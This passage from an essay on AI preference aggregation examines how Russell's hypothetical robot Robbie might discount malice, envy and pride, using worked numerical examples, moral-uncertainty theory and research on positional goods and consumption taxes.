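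This example requires everybody to dislike everybody else, because a single person who was indifferent to the others would vote for 3 and break the agreement. Envy and pride alone could not produce this agreement. If a change lowers at least one person's well-being, the person who loses the most does not improve her position relative to anybody. Under Russell's formula, her envy does not fall and her pride does not rise to make up for her lost well-being, so she will always object.

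When people love each other, counting only their well-being can lead Robbie to choose an outcome that they all like less than another available one. Bob and his newborn daughter would both be happier with 4 units of food for him and 8 for her than with 6 each, but Robbie chooses 6 each. Chang's version avoids this by letting Bob give some of his food to his daughter.

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved a more general result in 2001. If a method of choosing policies considers anything besides how much utility each person gets, and tiny changes in people's well-being don't make its rankings jump, the method will sometimes choose a policy that everyone likes less than an alternative.

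Sen's torture example shows how this can happen. Suppose the poor person has a utility of 10 and the rich person 4 in both societies, and that under torture 3 of the poor person's 10 comes from sadistic pleasure. Robbie leaves out the 3 and prefers the tax by 14 to 11. If each person's utility in the society with torture rises by 0.1, both of them, including the victim, prefer that society. Robbie still chooses the tax, by 14 to 11.2.

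Kaplow and Shavell conclude that policymakers should count every preference, however objectionable. Shavell had once been less sure, suggesting in a 1987 book, as Chang notes, that the pleasure of beating someone up might not belong in social welfare.

Chang answers that fairness is for settling conflicts between people, so it isn't needed when everybody agrees. He would leave out external preferences except where everyone affected prefers the same outcome. His example is Sen's original version of the story about Mr A and the book, in which a prude feels as Mr A does, while his neighbour wants to read the book but would enjoy the prude's embarrassment even more. If Robbie counts only their personal preferences, the neighbour gets the book, although both would rather that the prude read it. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Chang would let them trade.

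Kaplow and Shavell find such a rule odd because a trivial change can reverse its result. Robbie counts everyone's preferences when a policy leaves one person a penny better off and everyone else much happier, but stops counting the external ones if that person ends up a penny worse off instead. Chang replies that the penny matters because, in the second case, someone is made worse off to satisfy other people's preferences about him. This reply is reasonable for a judge, but a machine would also have to measure everyone's utility to the nearest penny. It would do better to ask people whether they agree to the policy and to check that nobody has agreed out of fear.

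Someone persuaded by Harsanyi's argument about goodwill could be stricter. If I wish Alice and Bob well, I have no duty to help either of them hurt the other, even when they both ask me to. On that view, Robbie is right to give them 3 each. Either way, people so rarely agree on an outcome that is worse for everybody that these cases give a designer little reason to count malice in all the cases where people disagree.

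### Where to draw the line

Harsanyi knew that he had no clear way to separate the preferences his proposal should count from those it should exclude. In a footnote he credits the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate interests, and antisocial preferences would be one kind of illegitimate interest. But Nelson gave no clear formal test for telling the two apart. Harsanyi writes that a satisfactory theory of this distinction would be a major step forward for utilitarians, but he leaves it for another occasion.

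Russell's definition of negative altruism suggests asking whether Alice would still want Bob to be worse off if everything in her own life were held fixed. Voters who want to remove a corrupt minister mostly aren't negative altruists by this test, because they would choose honest government without hurting him if they could. Neither is an applicant who wants Bob's place at law school in order to become a lawyer. But an applicant who would want Bob kept out even after getting a place of his own is.

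The test depends on what belongs to Alice's own life. Chang points out that Dworkin never said what counts as a "good" that a person can have a personal preference about. If the word is defined broadly enough, any external preference can be recast as a personal one. A racist can say that he has no views about where other people live and just wants to live in a white neighbourhood. Chang supposes that Dworkin had a narrower meaning in mind, perhaps limited to a person's own physical and sensory experiences. Russell's examples of intrinsic well-being, such as warmth, food and safety, are about as narrow. But a list this narrow also leaves out things that people reasonably want for themselves, such as a career they can respect.

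Even with a good definition, some people who aren't malicious would fail the test. Suppose a woman wants an old war criminal to go to prison. He is harmless now, and his punishment wouldn't deter anyone. She wants him to be worse off even though nothing in her own life would change. Many people would call this justice, though Russell would call it revenge. Someone who thinks the rich have too much, and would like them to have less even if nobody else gained, would also fail the test.

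Counting only well-being avoids judging these motives, since it excludes the woman's wish along with the racist's and the philanthropist's. It is therefore the easiest of the three procedures to apply even-handedly. But Chang warns that a rule against all political and moral preferences also excludes ones most people admire, such as a commitment to equality.

Courts have drawn lines of this kind without a complete theory. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the US Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court accepted that private biases might be beyond the reach of the law, but held that the law cannot "directly or indirectly, give them effect".

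A designer could exclude sadism and open racial hatred but count any doubtful preference. This fits Harsanyi's wording, since he wrote of "clearly" antisocial preferences, and it also fits Russell's caution. But it would not protect Bob from a thousand people who each dislike him very slightly. Nobody would call any of them clearly antisocial, but together they can do him more harm than one sadist.

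## Giving hostile preferences reduced weight

A designer who can't clearly separate hostile preferences that count from those that don't could give all of them reduced weight. In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers giving "little or no weight" to pride and envy, as with sadism and malice, but he doesn't work out how small the weight should be or what rule would set it.

The simplest rule is to multiply every negative coefficient by the same factor. If the factor is 0.5, malicious Alice's coefficient of −0.5 counts as −0.25. Bob's effective weight is then 0.75, and he gets 5.1 of the 12 units of food, compared with 4 under full counting and 6 if Robbie ignores her malice. Alice also has less reason to lie than she would if Robbie ignored her malice. By passing it off as a greater need for food, she could get 8 units. That is 2 more than she would get by being honest if Robbie ignored malice,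 but only 1.1 more if he halves it.

Halving hostile preferences protects Bob less against a large group, and no fixed factor above zero protects him against a large enough one. When 1,000 people each have a coefficient of −0.002 towards him, his weight is −1 if their hostility counts fully and 0 if it is halved. If another 1,000 such people join them, his weight is −1 even with halving. At a factor of 0.1, 5,000 such people would reduce Bob's weight to 0. To keep it above zero against a million of them, the factor would have to be below 0.0005, which is hard to distinguish from ignoring hostility altogether.

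### Floors and caps

A floor sets a minimum for everyone's effective weight. With a floor of 0.5, Robbie adds up people's coefficients for Bob as usual, but uses 0.5 if the total is lower. A cap limits how much other people's combined hostility can reduce a person's weight. With a cap of 0.5, Robbie adds up the negative coefficients separately and subtracts at most 0.5 for them.

The table shows Bob's effective weight under each rule.

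| Who has feelings about Bob | Full counting | Halving | Floor of 0.5 | Cap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enemy (−0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 people (−0.002 each) | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 people (−0.002 each) | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same 2,000 and three close friends (0.5 each) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Halving is the only rule that helps Bob against a single determined enemy, but only the floor and the cap protect him against any number of mild ones. With a floor above 0 or a cap below 1, Robbie never treats Bob's suffering as a benefit. In the Colosseum example, a cap of 0.5 means that the spectators' pleasure can offset at most half of what the victim loses, however many of them watch. None of these rules applies if Robbie classes that pleasure as part of the spectators' own well-being rather than as a feeling about the victim.

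The cap preserves what Bob's friends add to his weight, whereas the floor lets his enemies cancel all of it. But the cap is more sensitive to measurement errors. In the earlier case of a thousand people indifferent to Bob, a cap of 0.5 stops Robbie's negative errors from cancelling the positive ones, so Bob's weight is about 20.5 instead of 1. Halving gives about 11, and the floor gives about 1.4 on average because Robbie applies it only after the errors have mostly cancelled.

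Both the floor and the cap still allow Robbie to treat Bob quite badly. If Bob's weight is 0.5, Robbie would take two units of well-being from him to give slightly more than one to somebody with a weight of 1, and would do the same to every member of a hated minority. Neither rule makes up for kindness that Bob doesn't receive. If a thousand people each have a coefficient of 0.1 towards his neighbour, the neighbour's weight is 101, and Robbie would give Bob about 0.06 of the 12 units. A designer could avoid this by setting the floor at half the average weight instead of at a fixed number. If most people had weights of around 101, Bob would then get 4 units.

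A designer can use a floor or a cap without believing it is a moral truth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns against confusing the rule a system uses to combine preferences with the standard its designers are trying to meet. Designers should pick the rule that best serves that standard, given what the system can find out. A designer who thinks all preferences count could therefore add a floor because Robbie's estimates are unreliable, while one who thinks hostility should count for nothing could accept a floor because Robbie can't remove a dislike of −0.002 that it can't detect.

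### Doubt about the motive

One reason for a discount is that Robbie may not know why Alice wants Bob to be worse off. Suppose her behaviour shows a coefficient of −0.5. Robbie thinks there is a 60 percent chance that this is malice and a 40 percent chance that Bob has wronged her and she has a legitimate grievance. The designer wants malice to count for nothing and a grievance to count in full. The expected coefficient is then

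0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2

This gives Bob a weight of 0.8, so Robbie divides the food about 6.7 to 5.3 in Alice's favour. That split is wrong either way, because each of them should get 6 if Alice is malicious, and Alice should get 8 and Bob 4 if she has a grievance.

It is still the best choice Robbie can make without learning more. The next table gives the loss from each division, which is how far its total falls short of the highest total Robbie could have reached if it had known the motive.

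| Division (Alice–Bob) | Loss if malice | Loss if grievance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–6 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.034 |
| 8–4 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 6.7–5.3 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.023 |

The compromise avoids the large mistakes but leads to a small one. The table also shows that finding out the truth is worth 0.023, about as much good as a seventh of a unit of food does for someone who already has six. Robbie should investigate if doing so would sacrifice less than that. For example, it might get Bob to apologise and pay for the damage, then see whether Alice is satisfied.

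Many decisions don't allow a compromise. If Alice wants Robbie to report Bob's unlicensed extension to the city, Robbie must either report it or not. Robbie can then use the expected weight only to decide whose side to take, and if it decides wrongly, the losing side may suffer all the harm.

Discounting for doubt can also go wrong when many people dislike Bob, because their reasons may well be connected. Suppose a thousand people dislike him, and each has a 40 percent chance of having a grievance. If their reasons are unrelated, about 400 of them will have one, and Bob's weight should be about 0.2, which is what Robbie calculates. But suppose instead that either Bob cheated the whole village or the whole village is prejudiced against his family. On these assumptions, the right weight is −1 if he cheated them and 1 if they are prejudiced, so 0.2 is far off in both cases. At −1, Robbie would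 hurt Bob for the sake of hurting him. A thousand people with a small but genuine complaint shouldn't be able to bring that about, so a designer who discounts for doubt still needs a floor or a cap.

### Doubt about morality

Even when the designer is certain that a preference is malicious, she may be unsure whether it should count. Smart and Hare would count it, and Harsanyi and Dworkin would not. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should handle such doubts as they handle doubts about facts. On their view, a person should multiply how strongly each moral theory favours an option by the probability she gives that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

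In one of their examples, a doctor has a single vial of medicine for a dying woman and a dying chimpanzee. The whole vial would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. The doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Giving the whole vial to either patient has an expected value of 50, while splitting it has an expected value of 73.5. Splitting is slightly wrong on both views, but it avoids the risk of doing something terrible.

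Suppose the designer gives these probabilities to three views about Robbie:

- Full counting: 40 percent.
- Leaving out only hostile preferences, as Harsanyi proposed in 1977: 35 percent.
- Leaving out all preferences about other people, as Dworkin proposed: 25 percent.

Hostile preferences count only under full counting, so their factor is 0.4. The factor can also reflect doubt about the motive. If there is a 40 percent chance that Alice has a grievance, and Harsanyi's view would count grievances, the factor rises to 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.54.

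These sums require putting the theories on a common scale, which is often the hardest part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes one way to do this, which is to find something the theories value equally. That is easy here, because all three views count a person's own well-being in full and disagree only about what to add to it. It would be much harder to include a view on which Bob has an absolute right not to be harmed for other people's enjoyment.

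The designer could avoid the problem of scales by acting on whichever view she finds most likely. She would then count hostility fully, because she gives that view 40 percent and each of the other two less, even though she thinks it 60 percent likely that hostility shouldn't count at all. If she regarded the other two views as versions of one theory, that theory would be the most likely, and she would give hostility no weight. MacAskill and colleagues reject the approach partly because it depends on how one divides up the theories.

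Doubt about morality affects the weight of kind preferences as well as malicious ones. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that philosophers have drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simply, and that its implications are much wider than they have noticed. In this example, kindness counts under full counting and on Harsanyi's view but not on Dworkin's, so its factor should be 0.75. A designer who discounts hostility because of moral doubt but gives kindness full weight applies her doubt selectively.

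### Russell's scepticism

In discussing how large the population should be, Russell doubts that probabilities for moral theories make sense in the way that probabilities for tomorrow's weather do. He asks, "What's the probability that Thanos is exactly right?", referring to a film villain who expects the survivors to be more than twice as happy if half of everyone disappears.

MacAskill and colleagues answer with an example from mathematics. Whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7 isn't a matter of chance, but someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is. They also point out that people may not know which kind of doubt they have. Someone who wonders whether a chicken is a person may be unsure what chickens can experience, or unsure what it takes to be a person, and it would be strange if she had to settle which before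 deciding what to eat. Robbie's designer could easily be in this position. If she hesitates over a woman's wish to see a harmless old war criminal in prison, she may not know whether she doubts the woman's motive or doubts that this kind of justice should count.

The π example shows that one can sensibly assign a probability to something that chance doesn't decide, but not where the designer's 40 percent comes from. Each of the ten possible digits turns up about equally often in π, whereas nobody has a comparable way of counting moral theories.

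Russell also worries that moral theories can differ so vastly in what they recommend that people have to resolve the uncertainty before they entrust momentous decisions to machines. Hostile preferences illustrate this. Suppose the designer is 99 percent sure that hostility should count for nothing and 1 percent sure that it should count fully. If 50,000 people each have a coefficient of −0.002 towards Bob, that 1 percent reduces his weight to zero, and with more people Robbie would start to harm him. Weighting hostility by moral uncertainty therefore amounts to multiplying it by a fixed factor, and enough hostile people can outweigh the reduction from any fixed factor above zero.

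One remedy is to weight each theory by its probability, regardless of the stakes it assigns. Lockhart's method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the gap between the best and worst available options as equal for every theory. If Robbie can either harm Bob or leave him alone, full counting then gets 1 percent of the weight, and Robbie leaves him alone. But with only two options, this means following the more probable side. Lockhart also rescales the theories separately for each decision, so a series of choices can turn out worse by every theory's standards.

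A limit on how much value anything can have would also stop tiny probabilities from dominating decisions. The usual objection to such a limit is that saving a third life shouldn't matter less because two others are already safe. A cap on hostility avoids this objection, since ten victims still count ten times as much as one. The cap makes the hostility of Bob's thousandth enemy count for less because he already has 999, which seems much easier to accept.

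Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that doubts about morality affect what anyone ought to do. On their view, if malice shouldn't count, the right weight is zero whatever the designer believes. They may be right, but a designer who doesn't know whether malice should count can't follow that rule. Waiting for the answer isn't neutral, since any robot already in use gives malice some weight, possibly zero. Russell's advice to settle the question first is sound for irreversible decisions, but for dividing up food, a provisional weight with a floor seems better than pretending to be certain.

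### Checking the weight

Once Robbie is in use, the designer can check the part of the discount that comes from doubt about motives. She could take 100 cases in which Robbie put the chance of malice at 60 percent and ask people to investigate them. If about 60 turn out to involve malice, the estimate is sound. If only 30 do, Robbie is discounting too heavily, and the factor should be 0.7 instead of 0.4. She should also check the results separately for different groups, since the investigators may share the prejudices they are looking for.

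To see whether hostility counts for too much, she could give Robbie two simulated people with the same needs but different numbers of enemies. If the one with more enemies repeatedly loses things that the other keeps, hostility is affecting the decisions, and she can measure by how much. Another warning would be people starting to exaggerate their dislikes or recruit others to share them, since they would do that only if they thought it worked. If hostility counts for too little, she should expect real complaints to have no effect, and some of the people making them to start presenting them as needs of their own. Malicious people would do the same, so she would have to investigate the complaints themselves.

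None of these checks can show whether a preference known to be malicious should count for anything. To decide that, the designer could run Robbie with several different weights and ask whether any of the results are unacceptable, which is roughly how Russell thinks people should choose between moral theories. In the case of Alice and Bob, the weight determines whether Bob gets 4 units or 6.

In other cases, whether these preferences are given reduced weight may hardly matter. *Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares two governments setting income taxes for people who care how their spending compares with other people's. A government that respects this concern typically raises marginal tax rates, because each person's spending makes others feel poorer. A government that disregards it often sets very similar tax rules, perhaps because it sees the extra work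 people do to keep up as wasted.

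## Whether pride and envy should be treated like malice

Russell's case for treating pride and envy like malice is that each can make one person happier purely because another has lost something. *Human Compatible* illustrates this with a story Russell heard from the economist Jeffrey Sachs. After a major flood in Bangladesh, Sachs met a farmer who had lost his home, his land, his livestock and one of his children. Sachs told him he must be terribly sad. The farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

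It is only an anecdote, and the farmer's motive isn't clear. He may have hated his neighbour, or he may have been glad to be the better off of the two. It would help to know how he would have felt if the neighbour had lost exactly as much as he had. That would have been no comfort to him if his motive was pride, but it still would have been if he was malicious enough.

Russell hesitates to ignore pride and envy because they are common and may be essential to self-esteem. Far more people want a better house than their neighbour's than would react to a flood as the farmer did.

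### Goods that people value by comparison

The American sociologist Thorstein Veblen described such wants in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He argued that people buy expensive things partly so that others will see them, which he called conspicuous consumption. The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in the 1970s. Russell's examples include cars, houses, an Olympic medal and an accent.

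Economic growth can give everyone a warm house, but only one household can have the best house in the street. Hirsch compared the contest for such goods to a crowd standing on tiptoe, in which nobody sees any better. Position is zero-sum, since Alice can move up relative to Bob only if he moves down relative to her. The effort people put into the contest is an additional loss.

Suppose Alice and Bob can each work evenings to buy a flashier car. The extra work reduces the worker's well-being by 2 units, and the new car is no more useful than the old one. Being ahead adds 3 units to either person's utility, and being behind subtracts 3. The table shows how their utilities change, with Alice's first.

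| | Bob keeps his old car | Bob buys a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps her old car | 0, 0 | −3, +1 |
| Alice buys a new one | +1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Alice is better off buying a new car whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. So they both buy, and end up level again but 2 units worse off. If each of them had a loyal robot, the robots would only bring about this outcome faster. A robot serving both could propose that they keep their old cars, though this gets harder when a whole city is competing.

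### How much people compare themselves

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked people to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, you earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would earn half as much but more than others.

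That is a strong preference. If well-being is the logarithm of income and people have no other feelings about each other, Russell's formula implies that anyone who chose the first world has envy and pride coefficients that add up to more than 0.5. But the question was hypothetical, and some people may have thought that a high relative income would let them buy scarce things, such as a house by the sea.

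People also care about position much more for some things than for others. According to *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects such findings, the 1998 survey put attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods and vacation time last. A second survey, from 2005, put health and safety among the least positional. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, used the same approach in France and got mostly similar results.

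Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, studied how people feel about their actual lives by matching Americans' reports of their own happiness with average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, this means that a pay rise for the whole neighbourhood would make nobody happier. Luttmer followed the same people over time, which helped him check that the result wasn't due to unhappy people moving to rich areas.

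In 2001, Norway's tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up a neighbour's income. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that this transparency widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. Because the website changed what people knew about each other's incomes, this is closer to an experiment than Luttmer's study, and better evidence that comparison itself affects how people feel. It doesn't separate envy from pride, because the gap would widen whether poorer people felt worse or richer people felt better.

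The broadest recent evidence comes from *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being in 109 nations* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026), which analysed survey answers from more than 90,000 people. Moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income ranking was associated with a 0.97-point rise in how people rated their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, about twice the difference associated with a college degree. Income itself had no clear effect once rank was taken into account. When incomes were adjusted for household size, rank no longer predicted well-being either, perhaps because people compare the incomes and possessions they can see without adjusting for the number of children.

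The link between rank and well-being was about 80 percent weaker in countries where people volunteer and help strangers the most than in countries where they do so the least. Russell hopes that living with purely altruistic machines may make people less proud and envious, and this finding at least suggests that the strength of these feelings isn't fixed. But the data are observational, so they can't show that volunteering and helping strangers weaken the effect of rank, or even that low rank makes people unhappy.

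In a laboratory, researchers can sell people something whose only use is comparison. Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, had 224 people earn tokens worth 50 pence by moving sliders. They could spend the tokens on digital "decals", which disappeared at the end of each round. Everyone then saw how many decals the other three members of their group had bought. In an average round, nearly two-thirds of people bought none.

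Later, Freer and colleagues let people change their purchase after seeing what the others had bought, and the share who bought any decals roughly doubled. Their spending rose about one for one with the group's average. Some of the increase may have occurred because the game became more interesting. In half of the sessions, people could see the usernames of others in their group. They bought about one more decal per round than people in anonymous groups. That difference could be due to chance, but their spending also declined less over time.

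These studies disagree about how the size of the gap matters. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that in most countries only rank mattered, and that it made little difference whether the people above earned slightly more or far more. Freer and colleagues rejected a model based on rank, because people rarely bought just enough decals to overtake someone. Their data best fitted a model in which envy and pride become less sensitive to the gap as it widens. Stanley and colleagues found the opposite, with sensitivity growing faster than the gap. The settings were very different, so all of these findings could be right. Robbie therefore has good reason to learn how each person responds to gaps, rather than assume, as Russell does, that the response is linear.

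### How envy differs from malice

An envious Bob and a malicious Bob don't want the same things, though envy has few defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who defend the emotions nearly always make an exception for envy, and Spinoza, whom the philosopher Walters quotes, called it "hatred itself".

Suppose a drought lowers Alice's and Bob's well-being by 1 unit each. In Russell's formula, an envious Bob is exactly 1 unit worse off, however envious he is, because the gap between them hasn't changed. Envy therefore never makes an equally shared loss attractive to him. But a malicious Bob with a caring coefficient of −1.5 is half a unit better off, so he will be glad of the drought.

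Envy can also be relieved without harming anyone. If Alice has 10 units and Bob has 4, raising Bob to 10 ends his envy just as well as lowering Alice to 4. If Bob is malicious, nothing Robbie gives him will satisfy his wish for Alice to suffer. And if envy counts only when Bob has less than Alice, an envious Bob has no reason to want her to fall below 4, while a malicious Bob would still want her to lose more.

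Envy can still do harm. With an envy coefficient of 0.3, Bob would gain 0.9 if Robbie took 3 units from Alice and threw them away. A designer could count Bob's envy as an added reason to give him things, but not as a reason to destroy what Alice has. When the two share a fixed supply of food, helping Bob means taking from Alice, but if his envy counts only when he has less than she does, it never gives Robbie a reason to go past an even split.

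Pride is closer to malice than envy is, because a proud person needs somebody to be worse off than they are. If Robbie helps Bob to catch up, Bob's envy ends and so does Alice's pleasure in being ahead. Her pride is therefore a reason for Robbie not to help Bob, and Bob seems to have little reason to accept that.

### Envy and complaints about unfairness

Some of what looks like envy may be a complaint that deserves an answer. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the political philosopher John Rawls defines envy as hostility towards other people's greater good even when it takes nothing away from us. He calls resentment a moral feeling, because people who resent having less must believe that unjust institutions or someone's wrongdoing caused it, and must be prepared to explain what the injustice is.

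*Equality, Envy, and the Sense of Injustice* (Norman, 2002) draws on Rawls to defend equality against the charge that it is only disguised envy. Norman's example is the free rider, who benefits from a shared effort without doing a share of the work. Someone who has done the work can resent that without being envious.

Suppose Alice gets a promotion that Bob wanted, and Bob would now give up 1 unit of well-being if that reduced hers by more than 3. An envy coefficient of 0.5 could explain this, but so could Bob's belief that Alice got the job because her uncle runs the company. The formulas don't distinguish between these explanations. Freer and colleagues point out that one of their models of envy and pride is related to Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, in which the same kind of term represents a dislike of unequal outcomes.

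Robbie could test whether Bob is objecting out of fairness by seeing how he reacts when the uncle promotes him instead of Alice, or when a stranger loses a job in the same way. If Bob objects only when he is the one who loses, fairness probably isn't his main concern. Robbie could also ask him what was unfair about Alice's promotion and check whether his answer is true.

A willingness to make Alice worse off for nobody's benefit is weaker evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Envy* report Young's argument that the charge that egalitarians are envious would be more promising if they wanted to "level down" the better off even when nobody else could benefit. Young argues that none of the most prominent egalitarians are committed to this. Bob's wish to level down would therefore set him apart from them, but it might still come from a belief that nobody should keep what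 they got by cheating.

If Bob's complaint is sound, it would still be wrong to count it as envy. Robbie would add 0.5 times the gap to its sum, and might decide that Bob's unhappiness was too small to matter. But whether Bob was cheated doesn't depend on how upset he is. If he lost the job because of Alice's uncle, his claim to a fair process is just as good even if he is cheerful about the loss. And if the process was fair, being furious doesn't give him a claim to the job.

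Rawls also thinks envy can be excusable when no wrong has caused it. Sometimes a person has so much less than others that it damages his self-respect, and it would be unreasonable to expect him to feel differently. Rawls first works out his principles of justice by assuming that people aren't envious, then asks whether a society built on them would produce enough envy to undermine itself. He thinks it would not, because citizens would have equal standing in public life and would belong to many separate groups in which they mostly wouldn't notice how much richer others were.

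A designer could borrow this procedure. Robbie would first divide things as though nobody compared themselves with anyone else, and then check whether the division left some people so far behind that their self-respect suffered. Envy would act as a warning sign about large gaps, and Bob couldn't get a bigger share just by being more envious than his neighbours.

Economists also use the word "envy" in another sense. They call a division envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share than their own. Suppose Alice gets a piano and Bob a boat, and each prefers what they got. The division is envy-free even if Bob is unhappy that Alice's life is going better than his. If they split a cake and Bob would rather have Alice's larger piece, the division isn't envy-free, even if he feels no envy toward her. Robbie can test for this kind of fairness by asking each person to rank the shares,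 without learning how they feel about each other.

### Pride and self-esteem

A robot that gave pride no weight would misunderstand much of what people do. If Alice spent four years training for an Olympic medal, the robot would count her health and her enjoyment of running but place no value on her winning, so it might suggest giving everyone a medal.

Alice's pride in winning a race is acceptable because the other runners chose to enter, knowing that most of them would lose. Bob never entered a contest over whose house was bigger. Robbie could therefore help Alice win races while giving no weight to her wish that Bob's house stay small. The distinction is less clear with jobs and school places, because people can't easily opt out of competing for them.

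People can also respect themselves without being ahead of anyone. Russell thinks pride and envy may matter to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms of self-respect and admiration for others. He also cites social identity theory, a branch of psychology which holds that self-esteem depends partly on belonging to a group, on one's standing within it and on how the group compares with others. Some of this is competitive, but Bob can value his place in a choir without wanting anyone else to sing badly.

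Rawls counts self-respect among the goods that everyone needs whatever else they want. He means a person's sense that his aims are worth pursuing and his confidence that he can achieve them. *Rawlsian Self-Respect* (2012) describes an objection that Rawls's principles would not provide it. Critics argue that having the same liberties as everyone else may help a citizen see that he has equal standing, but is unlikely to convince him that his way of life is valuable. The same criticism applies to Robbie. By dividing the food equally, Robbie shows Bob that he counts as much as Alice, but 6 units of food won't change Bob's mind if he thinks he has wasted his life.

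Robbie could do more for Bob by helping him become good at something. If neighbors compete at only one thing, only one of them can win, but if Alice has the best garden and Bob is the best chess player, both can be proud. This works only if they care about different things, and people don't choose what they care about for convenience.

### A car in the street

Suppose Alice and Bob are equally well off. Robbie can give Alice either a sports car, which Bob will see parked in the street, or treatment for her back, which Bob will never notice. The treatment would raise her well-being by 4 units. Bob has an envy coefficient of 0.3, which applies only to what he can see, and Alice has no pride. Robbie could ignore Bob's envy, count it in full, or use it only to choose between gifts that are equally good for Alice.

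| Value of the car to Alice | Ignoring envy | Counting envy | Using envy only to break ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Either gift | Treatment (4 against 2.8) | Treatment |
| 5 | Car | Treatment (4 against 3.5) | Car |
| 6 | Car | Car (4.2 against 4) | Car |

When the gifts are equally useful, ignoring Bob's envy is a mistake, since Robbie may hurt him for no reason. When the car is worth 5, counting his envy leaves Alice 1 unit worse off and spares Bob a loss of 1.5. Some people will think that a reasonable trade, and others will wonder why Alice should get less because of how Bob feels about her property.

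Counting envy in full is much harder to justify when Alice has more neighbours. If four of them are mildly envious, each with an envy coefficient of 0.3, then each unit of benefit Alice gets from the car causes them a combined loss of 1.2 units. Robbie would then refuse to give her any car, however much it benefited her and even if no other gift were available.

Breaking ties avoids the veto and leaves Alice no worse off. Robbie only needs to know roughly which goods people compare, not how envious anyone is, and the surveys suggest that health, safety and time off are good choices for gifts. Exact ties are rare, so a designer might let Robbie choose the less visible gift whenever it is nearly as good, perhaps within 5 percent. Rawls similarly assumes that the rich in a just society would not show off their wealth to demean people with less.

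If Alice would enjoy Bob seeing the car as much as he would mind, the two feelings cancel in the sum, as in the earlier examples, so counting both would lead Robbie to the same choices as ignoring both. Under the tie-breaking rule, Robbie would still choose the treatment when the car was worth 4. Alice could object that the car is worth more to her because Bob will see it, but a designer who accepted that objection would be counting her pride.

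The greatest danger in avoiding comparisons is that Robbie could hide unfairness. Ten invisible gifts of 4 units each would put Alice 40 units ahead without Bob noticing. Norway's tax records widened the gap in happiness, but they also let people see how unequal incomes were, which they would need to know before they could object. So the rule should affect only what kind of gift Alice gets, not how much she gets compared with Bob. If Bob asks what Robbie has done for Alice, Robbie shouldn't mislead him.

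### Taxing the contest

Robbie can keep Bob from seeing one car, but it can't stop the people of a whole city from trying to outspend one another. The economist Robert Frank, in *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, proposes treating such spending like pollution. A charge on each tonne of waste gives a factory's owner a reason to produce less of it and lets the owner decide how. Frank has long argued for a tax on what each household spends, with higher rates for those who spend most.

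In the example of the two cars, any tax that costs a buyer more than 1 unit is enough. It would no longer be worth buying a new car, either to get ahead of the other person or to avoid falling behind. Both would keep their old cars and pay no tax, and each would be 2 units better off than before.

Governments can also shift spending towards things that people don't compare. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* describes work by Ng and others on this. If people compare their private possessions but not the quality of their environment, the government should spend more on the environment than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. But in Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, people were more likely to care about relative position for public goods than for private ones. For example, residents may want their town to have a better playground than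 the next town.

One objection is that the tax rewards envy. Because Bob dislikes Alice's car, the government makes it more expensive for her. If governments respond to envy, people also have a reason to exaggerate it.

One possible reply is that, in the example of the two cars, a planner who ignores pride and envy would recommend the same tax as one who counts them. The pleasure of being ahead and the pain of being behind add up to zero in every case, so the 4 units the tax saves Alice and Bob between them come entirely from the evenings they would have spent working. This illustrates Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's finding that the two kinds of government often set similar tax rules.

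Frank instead argues that much positional spending meets the test of Mill's harm principle, which he accepts, because it does large, tangible harm to people who can't easily avoid it. For example, when other parents bid up the price of houses near a good school, Bob has to pay more to send his daughter there, whether or not he envies them. Taxing the bidding then protects his money.

The reply works less well for goods that harm others only by causing envy. Suppose Alice loves driving and doesn't care what Bob has, and the new car gives her 2.5 units of enjoyment for 2 units of work. A tax of 1.2 would make her give it up, even though she isn't competing with anyone. A tax office can't distinguish her from a neighbour who wants the same car for show. Robbie might, if it noticed that she drives at five in the morning, when nobody is there to see the car.

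## Whether the machine needs a separate moral filter

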